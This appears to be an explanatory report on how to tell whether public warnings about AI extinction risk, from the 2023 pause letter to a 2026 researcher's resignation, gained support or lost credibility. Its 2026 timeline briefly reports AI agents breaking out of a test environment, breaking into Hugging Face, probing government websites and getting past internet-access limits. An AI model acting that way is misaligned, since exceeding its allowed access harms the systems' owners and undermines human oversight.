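# How to tell whether a public warning about AI risk helped or hurt

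## The warnings in question and the dispute over their effects

Since early 2023, AI researchers, company heads and activists have repeatedly warned the public that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone. They have used open letters, magazine articles, resignation statements, a book and street protests. Even people who share the worry disagree about whether these warnings helped. The question usually comes up in practical decisions. For example, a campaigner publishes a blunt article, and over the following weeks support grows and a senator takes up the subject, while critics, including some allies, complain that the cause now looks foolish. The campaigner then has to decide whether to do it again, and a foundation has to decide whether to fund it.

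In this report, an *episode* is one dated act of public advocacy, such as a letter, an article, a resignation statement or a protest. A *mobilization gain* is support that would not have come without the episode, in the form of members, money, staff, public backing or attention from politicians. A *credibility loss* is a fall, caused by the episode, in how much an audience trusts the speaker or other people who give similar warnings. The definition includes those other people because many of the complaints about blunt warnings come from colleagues who prefer milder ones and expect to lose trust along with the speaker.

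### The warnings of spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the pause letter in March 2023. About a week earlier, OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released its language model GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent audits. The letter said expressly that it was not calling for a halt to AI development in general. It raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as extinction, and its other demands included new regulators, legal liability for harm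 and ways of marking synthetic media.

On the first day, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories and led its report with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including that of Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award. Some early names were false. The Future of Life Institute (2023) explained that the letter had leaked early onto social media and that people had added names maliciously. It also conceded that not every genuine signatory agreed with the whole text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of existing AI systems, objected instead that it amplified a science-fiction scenario at the expense of present problems.

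Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for about two decades, thought the letter asked for far too little. In his TIME op-ed of the same month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would shut down large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI models), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as methods improve. His critics focused on what he wrote about enforcement. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was what it took to prevent large training runs.

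The article came up at a White House press briefing. The news site Futurism described it, in its own words rather than Yudkowsky's, as a demand to shut AI down "by any means necessary". People who already feared AI immediately disagreed about the article. Some said he had merely been frank about what it would mean to treat AI like nuclear proliferation. Others thought the proposal was suicidal if the target was a nuclear-armed country, and expected the article to drive away researchers who had begun to listen.

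Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI is built, left Google in May. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, he left to speak freely about risk, and he told the New York Times that he no longer believed general AI was decades away. His warning carried weight more because of who he was and because he had changed his mind than because of any programme he proposed.

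On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, released the extinction statement. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a moratorium or any particular law. David Krueger, the academic who suggested the format, hoped that a single sentence would attract wider agreement than a long letter. It did attract a broad group of signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, more than a hundred professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, replied that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". Sceptics asked why people who feared extinction kept building the technology. Some suspected a publicity exercise, or an attempt by the companies to shape regulation to their own advantage.

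### From the first protests to September 2026

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a rule that companies may train such systems only if they can guarantee safety. It first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Members later demonstrated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and outside OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024, and in May 2024 they protested in thirteen countries before the second summit, in Seoul. When governments at Bletchley signed a declaration acknowledging possible catastrophic risks, Meindertsma called it a small first step and asked for binding treaties.

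In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Like the TIME op-ed, it calls for an international halt, but it makes the case at much greater length. Reviewers disagreed about the book.

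In July 2026, after AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Lichtenberg reports that they asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, and that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Their request was more modest than the pause letter's, and they worked at the companies that would have to slow down.

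On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first large stage in making a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In statements quoted at length in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He suggested "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In a television interview he added that current models carry no risk of extinction, but the line about the end of the decade spread more widely. His posts drew more than 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI systems with human intentions,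 replied publicly that Coxon was right, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models so that risk prevention can keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the three steps: giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic would do on its own; setting common standards among AI companies in democratic countries; and coordinating with authoritarian governments, which is the hardest step. Altman promised to match the first step. Musk endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies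 could withhold new capabilities from public release. President Trump refused any slowdown. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated November, turned to principles for legislation.

### Two accounts of what blunt warnings do

Yudkowsky argued for bluntness in the TIME op-ed. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AI might cause extinction, they tended to answer that perhaps nobody should build it, then. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to persuade the industry, and concluded that such people deserved to know how bad things were and how much would have to be done. He also made the tactical argument that politicians would agree to such a large demand only once they realised that their own children would die if they carried on as usual. On that view, a warning toned down to sound reasonable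 would not persuade them to act. The article's only evidence is a few conversations that he heard about second-hand.

People who think plain speech widened the debate had more evidence to cite by September 2026. The idea is usually called the Overton window, after the policy analyst Joseph Overton. At any time, politicians can safely hold only some positions, and that range shifts as people repeat ideas that once sounded fringe. Lichtenberg applies this idea to Coxon. Talk of extinction had long been rare in the US Senate, yet within about 48 hours of the resignation, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto wrote that Coxon had taken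 safety concerns into the mainstream and that Amodei's essay would be better received because others had paved the way. Coxon complained that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit to fear in private. If he is right, their cautious wording had been misinforming the public.

All of this is stronger evidence that the debate moved than of what moved it. More senior people had already said most of what Coxon said. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg suspects that the audience had changed in the meantime, because public opinion had turned against new data centres during 2026. He also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible simply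 because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it can make agreement look wider than it is.

Amodei gave the opposing account in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published eight months before his own call for a slowdown. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024, when worry about AI was high, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. They used off-putting language that resembled religion or science fiction, and they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Even then, he thought a backlash was inevitable and that the issue would divide people along cultural lines and lead to political deadlock. He wrote that by 2025 and 2026 many political decisions were driven by AI's opportunities rather than its risks, although the real danger had come closer. He concluded that people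 should discuss the risks soberly and ask for limited rules until stronger evidence arrives.

Amodei's evidence is that loud warnings were followed by a political climate hostile to regulation. He calls his view of who rose to the top an impression, and in that passage he names no speaker or episode, so he could mean the TIME op-ed, the pause letter or anonymous accounts on X. His essay also contains a rival explanation. Near the end, he writes that trillions of dollars a year are at stake in AI, and that even the simplest restraints are hard to impose against interests of that size. Policymakers might well have turned away from AI risk for that reason even without the loud warnings. In a footnote, he adds that the public, unlike policymakers, does seem very concerned about AI risks, which would mean the backlash is mainly in government.

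In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected Amodei's whole account. He considered "doomerism", Amodei's word for the style Amodei disliked, a slur or at least a personal attack, and objected that Amodei was blaming the backlash on people for being too pessimistic or sounding like science fiction. Amodei's later conduct does not settle the dispute, because he can say that his September essay followed his own rule, since evidence missing in 2023 had emerged over the summer, while his opponents can answer that the essay found an audience because blunter people had spoken first. In that essay, Amodei also remarks that even his company's measured advocacy had brought accusations of hype and "doomerism".

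Even a moderately worded warning can lose trust if people doubt the speaker's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but disputed whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Coxon anticipated this kind of charge. He wrote that his statement was no "marketing stunt", and he told the news site Axios, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Yudkowsky's critics, by contrast, mostly believed he was sincere but thought his proposal was mad.

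### Different audiences

Both accounts can be true of the same episode because the general public, the press, officials and AI researchers read a warning with different knowledge and different things at stake. A member of the public who had just tried ChatGPT might take from the TIME op-ed mainly that someone knowledgeable wanted AI development to stop, and find that reasonable. A journalist could write a headline about the airstrikes. An official had to consider a policy that accepts some risk of war, and researchers at AI companies read that their work should end. The September 2026 warnings also divided officials, with Cruz and Sanders echoing the alarm while Trump refused to slow down.

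Campaigners also disagree about how far a loss of trust spreads. When only a handful of people were warning about AI, an outsider could easily judge all of them by the most extreme. Once Hinton, Bengio and Musk had spoken too, each with his own reputation, a reader who thought Yudkowsky absurd could still believe the others. The timing of a loss is also uncertain. An article may win support in its first month but reduce trust years later, if AI keeps advancing, no disaster follows, and people remember the warning as a false alarm.

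## What it means to say that one episode helped or hurt

### The outcome without the episode

The effect of an episode is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it, with everything else left to run its course. Suppose 46% of the public supports a pause in AI development some weeks after an open letter, and 38% would have supported one on the same date if nobody had published the letter. The letter then raised support by 8 percentage points. These figures, like all the later figures for support and volunteers, are invented. The outcome without the episode is called the *counterfactual*, and nobody can observe it.

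*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the effect of a treatment as Y(u, t) − Y(u, c), where u is the unit (a pupil, say, or a country), t is the treatment, c is whatever the unit gets instead, and Y is the measured outcome. One of the two terms is always missing, because a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the standard one. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". For the pause letter, the unit might be the American public in April 2023. The letter had already appeared by then, so we cannot observe the outcome for that same public without it.

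Holland described two ways around the problem, and both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The first is to assume that the unit would have stayed as it was. People know that a switch turned on the light because the room was dark a moment earlier and they see no other reason why it would have changed. Holland noted that they would have grounds for doubt if the light had been flicking on and off by itself. A campaigner who compares polls from the weeks before and after a letter makes the same assumption about public opinion, which could have changed for other reasons in spring 2023. The second way is to expose some units and not others, and estimate the average effect. A researcher can do this by showing an article to a random half of a group of readers. But that gives the effect of reading the article, while publishing it also exposes the country to the replies, jokes and headlines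 that follow.

As Holland stressed, an effect is always relative to some alternative, and people who argue about blunt warnings often have different alternatives in mind. Suppose that support for a halt was 32% after Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed, but would have been 30% if he had published nothing and 33% if he had left out the sentence about airstrikes. The op-ed then helped by 2 percentage points compared with silence and hurt by 1 point compared with the milder version. A defender and a critic could accept all three numbers and still disagree about whether it helped. Which comparison matters depends on the decision being made. A foundation deciding whether to fund an article at all needs the comparison with silence, while an editor deciding whether to cut the sentence needs the comparison with the milder version.

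Without the episode, other events would still have run their course. If the pause letter had not appeared, somebody else might have published a similar one a few weeks later, and reporters who wanted a story about the dangers of AI would have found other people to quote. In that case, the letter mainly made a change happen sooner. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) define a cause of a case of disease as something that was necessary for it to occur when it did, with other conditions fixed. By that definition, a resignation that leads a senator to speak out in September rather than November caused the September speech, although by the following year it may have made no difference. Any estimate of an effect should therefore specify the date at which the effect is measured. The replies and mockery that an episode provokes are part of its effect,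 so an evaluator should not hold them fixed.

### Three questions that people run together

"Did it help?" can mean at least three things: whether the episode had any effect, what share of some change it caused, and whether it was worth doing. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

An episode can have an effect even when nothing visibly changes. If support stays at 40% after a letter but would otherwise have slipped to 36%, the letter's effect was 4 points, though there was no rise to divide among causes. Asking what share of a change each cause produced means starting from a change that has happened and looking for its causes. Holland distinguished this from asking what effect a given cause has, and thought statistics had more to offer on the second question.

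Whether an episode was worth doing depends on the money and time it took and what else the same people could have done. A letter that raises support by 8 points was a poor choice if the same staff could have raised it by 12 in another way. It may also have been sensible to try a letter that ended up achieving nothing. "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), by the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy analyst Mark Schmitt, illustrates this with the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions. Among other similarities, both campaigns took more than a decade, spent heavily and won support from parts of business. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt wrote that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". If so,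 the outcome is weak evidence of which campaign had the better plan.

Arguments about the September 2026 warnings tend to confuse separate questions. Senator Cruz's alarm so soon after Coxon's resignation is some evidence that the resignation affected what senators said. It is much weaker evidence about how much of the Senate's new interest was due to Coxon, since AI agents had been breaking into other organisations' systems that summer. It is hardly any evidence about whether the next worried employee should resign in public, because that resignation will be less novel.

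### When two causes work together

Dividing credit for a change in opinion between two events is hard even when every number is known. Suppose that support for a pause would be 30% with neither a letter nor a new AI product, 34% with the letter alone, 38% with the product alone, and 46% with both. The letter alone adds 4 points and the product alone adds 8, but together they add 16. The extra 4 points come only from the combination, perhaps because people who have just tried the product take the letter more seriously.

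How much the letter added depends on which event comes first in the calculation. If the letter comes first, it raises support from 30% to 34%, or 4 points. If the product comes first, the letter raises support from 38% to 46%, or 8 points. Simple subtraction compares what happened with what would have happened without the letter, so it always counts the letter last and gives 8 points. Subtracting the product in the same way gives 12 points, because support would have been 34% without it. The two results add up to 20 points, although support rose by only 16.

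The Shapley value is a standard way to settle this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of players who cooperate in a game. Each player's share is the average of what that player adds on joining, taken over every order in which the players could join.

| Order | Letter adds | Product adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter first | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Product first | 8 | 8 | 16 |
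| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The letter gets 6 points and the product 10, which is the effect each would have had alone plus half of the 4 joint points.

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists Shapley's three conditions. *Efficiency* means that the shares add up to the whole, and that a player who never changes anything gets nothing. *Symmetry* means that interchangeable players get equal shares. *Linearity* means that dividing April's change and May's change separately, then adding the results, gives each event the same credit as dividing the two months' change together. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, a blog post for charitable donors, points out that only one formula satisfies these conditions. Anyone who accepts the conditions therefore has to accept the 6 and the 10, but one can reasonably reject the conditions. For example, the product does twice as much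 on its own as the letter does, so it is not obvious that the letter deserves half of the joint points. Splitting those points in proportion to the separate effects would give the letter a total of about 5.3.

The result also depends on who counts as a player. Suppose the product needed a language model, a website and free access to have any effect on opinion. If an evaluator lists these as three separate causes, four players share the joint points, and the letter's credit falls from 6 to 5 even though the events are the same. Sempere found a much larger difference in an example where a charity sends vaccination reminders and a government provides the clinics. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one player, and for about 45,000 if it counts as ten.

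An evaluator would also need numbers she does not have. The example uses four levels of support, but a pollster could measure only the 46% after both events. A poll taken before either event might show 30%, but that is support at an earlier date. Ten events would have 1,024 possible combinations, only one of which happened.

The Shapley value works better than subtraction when several causes would each have been enough. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus and would have done so without the other, so by subtraction neither made any difference. Sempere also gives a harmful case, in which ten people each release a dangerous AI model and the first release is enough to cause all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the damage would have happened without them, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of it. Blunt warnings could work the same way. If several activists publish wild claims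 in the same month, and any one of them would have been enough to make officials stop listening, then by subtraction none of them did any harm.

That makes the Shapley value useful for assigning credit or blame afterwards, for instance when a funder wants to reward the groups behind a success, but it is a poor guide to what to do next. Suppose the product is coming out whatever the campaigners do, and they can either publish the letter or spend the same effort on local meetings, which would add 7 points in any circumstances. With the product on sale, the letter would raise support from 38% to 46% and the meetings would raise it to 45%, so the campaigners should publish the letter. If they went by the Shapley value, they would choose the meetings, because the letter's value is only 6.

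Sempere disagrees and recommends the Shapley value for decisions as well. He imagines twenty people who can either all join one project worth 100, which fails if anyone stays out, or each run a small project worth 10. If they count the difference each would make by joining, each counts 100, so they all join and together produce 100. With the Shapley value, each counts only 5 for joining, so they all choose the small projects and produce 200. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* raises a similar worry, that careless counterfactual reasoning leads people to misjudge their own contribution and then decide badly. Allied groups that plan together do face this danger, because they might each count the same joint letter as their own success, but it does not apply to a company that will release its product regardless. It makes sense to treat settled decisions as part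 of the background and share credit only among people who are still deciding. When only one decision is left open, the Shapley value and plain subtraction give the same answer, as Sempere himself notes.

### Attribution and contribution

People who evaluate aid programmes and political campaigns ran into the same difficulty, and many responded by claiming *contribution* rather than *attribution*. To claim contribution is to say only that an episode was one of the causes of a change, without giving it a stated share, such as 6 of the 16 points, as attribution requires.

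The best-known method for supporting a contribution claim is contribution analysis, which John Mayne developed from 1999 onwards. His short guide, ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), distinguishes two questions. The first is to what extent a programme caused an outcome, which Mayne thought was often impossible to answer, or meaningless when many factors were at work. The second is whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference. To conclude that it did, an evaluator needs evidence that there was a plausible account of how the programme would work, that its staff did what they had planned, that the expected chain of results followed, and that other influences either mattered little or have been taken into account.

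To evaluate an open letter, an evaluator would start with a question narrow enough to answer, such as whether the letter helped bring about a particular parliamentary hearing. She then lists the steps that should connect the two: newspapers report the letter, the committee's staff read the reports, a member asks for a hearing, and the committee holds one. For each step, she notes what has to be true for it to work and what else could explain it. For example, the staff might have been planning a hearing since ChatGPT came out. She then collects the existing evidence, finds the weakest step, looks for more evidence about it, and revises her account.

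Mayne allowed for claims of different strength. The weakest requires the evaluator to confirm only that the programme delivered what it promised, and relies on theory for the rest. That is enough for a vaccination campaign, because earlier campaigns have shown that vaccinated people become immune. Nobody has shown anything comparable for open letters. The signatures on the pause letter show only that people signed it, so an evaluator who wants to claim more has to trace the later steps. Those steps get harder to trace as the organisers' influence becomes less direct. The organisers controlled the text, could influence the press fairly directly, and could influence legislation only through other people.

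An episode can also contribute to a result without making a difference overall. In a later brief, *Making causal claims* (Alliance Bioversity-CIAT), Mayne describes a contributory cause as a necessary part of a package of factors that together were enough to produce the result. Philosophers call this an INUS cause, which *Models of Causality and Causal Inference* (2022) spells out as an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The package is "unnecessary" because a different one might have produced the same result. For example, a letter, a popular product and an ambitious committee chairman might together have led to a hearing. If the chairman would have used a magazine article in place of the letter, then the letter contributed to the hearing, but the hearing would have happened without it. Someone who has shown that an episode contributed therefore still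 has to ask what would have taken its place.

Contribution analysis does not show how much an episode mattered either. Mayne (2019) wrote in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors* that the method does not by itself estimate the relative importance of causes, and that their relative importance probably has no numerical answer. The method is also laborious. Nielsen and Lemire (2026) reviewed 33 journal articles on it in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* and quoted two experienced users who could not promise to rigorously analyze more than a few causal links.

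In most uses of the method, the evaluator starts from the result that the programme's staff wanted. For blunt warnings, she would need a second chain that leads to the harm: the article leads to mocking coverage, and a researcher who sees it thinks less of everyone who talks about extinction and then turns down an invitation to sign the next statement. Each of those steps needs evidence, just as the steps towards a hearing do. A colleague's belief that the article did damage is not enough, and neither is a campaigner's belief that it worked. In a 2019 paper on the method, Mayne held that stakeholders' opinions about a contribution are not central to establishing it.

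Teles and Schmitt were more pessimistic, and thought the chains of causes in politics so unclear that evaluating a particular project is "almost impossible". They argued that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation, and that groups routinely benefit from what others have done. They advised foundations to judge their grants as a whole over the longest feasible period, and to judge the advocates rather than single acts of advocacy. In their view, a good evaluator works like an intelligence analyst, using long experience to weigh partial and self-interested accounts. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review presents their position as one side of a debate about whether objective evidence can be used to evaluate advocacy.

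They are probably right that nobody can say precisely what one op-ed did to American politics. But their advice suits a foundation with dozens of grants better than a campaigner with one article to publish or withhold. An evaluator who judges only organisations also cannot say that a good organisation made a bad mistake. And the trained judgement they recommend still includes a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Others can criticise that guess more easily if the evaluator writes it down.

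### Setting losses against gains

When an episode wins support but damages credibility, its net effect depends on whether the campaign gains more support than it later loses. Suppose an article brings a campaign 100 volunteers who would not otherwise have joined, and the campaign plans ten more episodes that would normally bring 50 volunteers each, or 500 in all. Suppose also that a given percentage loss of credibility reduces later recruitment by the same percentage. A 10% loss would then mean 50 fewer later volunteers, leaving the campaign 50 ahead, while a 25% loss would mean 125 fewer, leaving it 25 worse off than if it had never published. The break-even point is 20%, which is the 100 volunteers gained divided by the 500 expected later.

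The break-even point is useful because credibility is hard to measure. A campaigner may have no idea whether an article cost 3% or 8% of the public's trust, but if the break-even point is 20%, she does not need to know. It also shows which assumptions matter most:

- If 60 of the 100 volunteers would have joined within the year anyway, the real gain is 40 and the break-even point drops to 8%.
- If trust recovers, the article can do more damage at first and still pay off. A 25% loss that shrinks by a fifth with each later episode costs about 56 volunteers instead of 125.
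- If the loss also falls on allied groups, which between them plan another twenty episodes of the same size, 1,500 future volunteers are at stake and the break-even point is below 7%.

The last of these may partly explain why blunt campaigners and their more cautious colleagues disagree. A 10% loss is worthwhile for a speaker who counts only her own campaign's volunteers, but not for the movement as a whole if her allies really do lose as much trust as she does. The two sides could therefore disagree even if they work from the same facts and calculate correctly.

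The gains and losses from a warning do not come in one unit. The pause letter may have brought signatures, news coverage and a few calls from officials, and somewhat reduced goodwill among researchers. To add these up, someone has to decide how much goodwill a call from an official is worth, and that is a judgement about strategy on which reasonable people differ. Teles and Schmitt said that donors do themselves a disservice by looking for a single measure of influence. An evaluator can instead report each effect separately. If the effects are all good or all bad, she does not need to weigh them against each other. If they are mixed, she can work out how heavily the losses would have to count for the verdict to change, and leave readers to decide whether they should count that much.

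Converting every effect into a number of volunteers also hides the fact that gains and losses often fall on different audiences. An article might attract 100 students and put off five senior researchers at AI companies. The students cannot do what the researchers might have done, such as testifying as insiders or refusing to work on a dangerous system. But a campaign loses very little if trust falls among people who would never have joined, funded or listened to it. The loss depends on how much trust fell among the people whose help or decisions the campaign needs, so an average across the whole population could make it look larger or smaller than it is.

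Early verdicts are unreliable because some effects take years to appear. A campaign can count new members within a week, because they fill in a form, but a researcher who decides two years later not to answer the campaign's email leaves no record. A tally made in the first month will therefore usually show the gains and miss much of the loss. Sometimes the loss comes first. Critics may ridicule an article on the day it appears, while a reader it persuaded might first act on it years later, when she has a job in government. Teles and Schmitt give an example of a slow gain from the American women's movement. The campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment failed to change the constitution, but it led to court decisions that achieved much of what its supporters wanted. Gains can also disappear. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, celebrated at the time as a bipartisan success, was gradually undone in later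 years.

Their remedy, to use the longest feasible period, lets an evaluator see more of the gains and losses, but it also gives elections, products and accidents more time to change the outcome. A one-week window around the TIME op-ed would have contained fewer other events, but almost none of the damage that its critics predicted. It therefore makes sense to choose several dates in advance, for example one month, one year and three years after the episode, and to give a separate verdict for each.

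## Why events close together are hard to separate

A short window around an episode excludes other events only if they happened well before or after it. The warnings of spring 2023 and September 2026 came so soon after product launches, security failures and one another that even a two-week window usually contains several of these events.

### Two timelines

The first timeline covers six months.

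| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the pause letter |
| 29 March 2023 | Newspapers report the pause letter; TIME publishes Yudkowsky's op-ed |
| 1 May 2023 | The New York Times reports that Hinton has left Google |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies before a US Senate subcommittee and asks for licensing of powerful models |
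| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement |

The pause letter carries an earlier date, but most of the public could not have heard of it until newspapers reported it on 29 March, the day the TIME op-ed appeared. Even a daily poll could not have separated their effects. Two days later, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, which gave reporters another reason to write about the dangers of AI.

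The second timeline covers less than four months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July 2026 | AI agents belonging to OpenAI break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| Late July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic each disclose break-ins by their own models |
| 26 August 2026 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model; Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
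| 8 September 2026 | Coxon announces his resignation |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 15 September 2026 | Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headline a forum on AI in Washington |
| By 25 September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models |
| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections |

OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks in August, so "the training pause" can mean that pause or the one in September. News agencies disagreed about what prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got past limits on its internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either incident, rather than the public warnings, could explain the pause.

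Smaller events also occurred between the major ones. In the week Coxon resigned, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, Fortune reported. The midterm campaign had begun before September. *Data centres to deepfakes*, by Birnbaum and Allison, reports that by June voters were already blaming AI for higher electricity bills and fearing for their jobs, and technology investors were funding candidates who favoured looser rules.

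### How the effects get mixed together

When a product release both worries people and prompts someone to issue a warning, worry rises after the warning even if nobody reads it. GPT-4 was a *common cause* of this kind in spring 2023, because the pause letter used the model as its threshold and its organisers could hardly have written it in that form a month earlier. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that interest in AI had already jumped after ChatGPT came out, although overall sentiment towards AI did not shift significantly. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a study of newspaper headlines which found that coverage increased and became more negative after the launch. The 2026 break-ins were also a common cause. In a statement quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Coxon called the Hugging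 Face attack a "warning shot" that had made agreements between American companies more viable.

Studying more episodes does not remove this bias. If people tend to issue warnings just after alarming events, worry will rise after most warnings, even if the warnings have little effect. These events can also hide a loss of credibility. After a summer of break-ins, public trust in people who warn about AI may rise, even if one of them has just reduced trust in the others by overstating the case.

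*Bundling* is a simpler problem. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. At least four events fell between the two polls: the release of Astra, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the Washington forum. If each simply added its own effect, and nothing else changed, an evaluator would have one equation:

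a + b + c + d = 3

Coxon's resignation could account for all 3 points. Or it could have added 5 points while Amodei's essay took away 2, because some people found it reassuring that a chief executive wanted to slow down. Interviewing ten times as many people would measure the 3-point change more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much each event contributed. More frequent polls would help, but pollsters rarely know when to run them. The Politico poll described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) began on 13 September, and the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) on 16 September. Both began after Amodei published his essay, as did the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, so none of the three can separate the essay's effect from that of Coxon's resignation.

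Some effects can begin before the event itself. The organisers of the pause letter asked people to sign it before it appeared, so any change in researchers' views could have begun then. Other effects arrive late. The Straits Times noted that the House of Representatives was in recess until November. Even a warning that persuaded most of its members could not have led to a House vote before the midterms, and by the time of a later vote, members would also have been reacting to the election results.

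One episode can also provoke the next. The Blaze reported that warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted Amodei to write his essay. If that is right, an evaluator who subtracts the essay's effects will underrate Coxon. If Amodei would have published on 12 September anyway, the essay is a *confounder*, an outside event that affects the same outcome at the same time, and an evaluator who leaves its effects in will overrate Coxon. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, a guide by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández to estimating the effects of events that occur during a poll, calls events provoked by the original one *collateral events* and independent ones *simultaneous events*. The Blaze's only evidence for the link was the order of events, and the break-ins had given Amodei a separate reason to write.

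Finally, an episode's effect depends on what came before it. The break-ins may have made people readier to listen to Coxon than they had been to Leike in 2024. In that case, an employee could not use even a perfect estimate of Coxon's effect to predict what resigning would do in a year without such events. Muñoz and colleagues suggest studying several events of the same kind, so that the peculiarities of each average out. That works for terrorist attacks, which are numerous, but only a handful of AI researchers have resigned so publicly.

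### Projecting the earlier trend

The most obvious remedy is an *interrupted time series*. An evaluator fits a trend to repeated measurements from before the episode, extends it past the date, and treats the gap between the extended trend and the later measurements as the effect. Suppose support for a pause has been rising by 1 point a month and stands at 40% just before a letter. Two months later, the trend alone would have brought it to 42%. If a poll then finds 45%, the estimated effect is 3 points, rather than the 5 points a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

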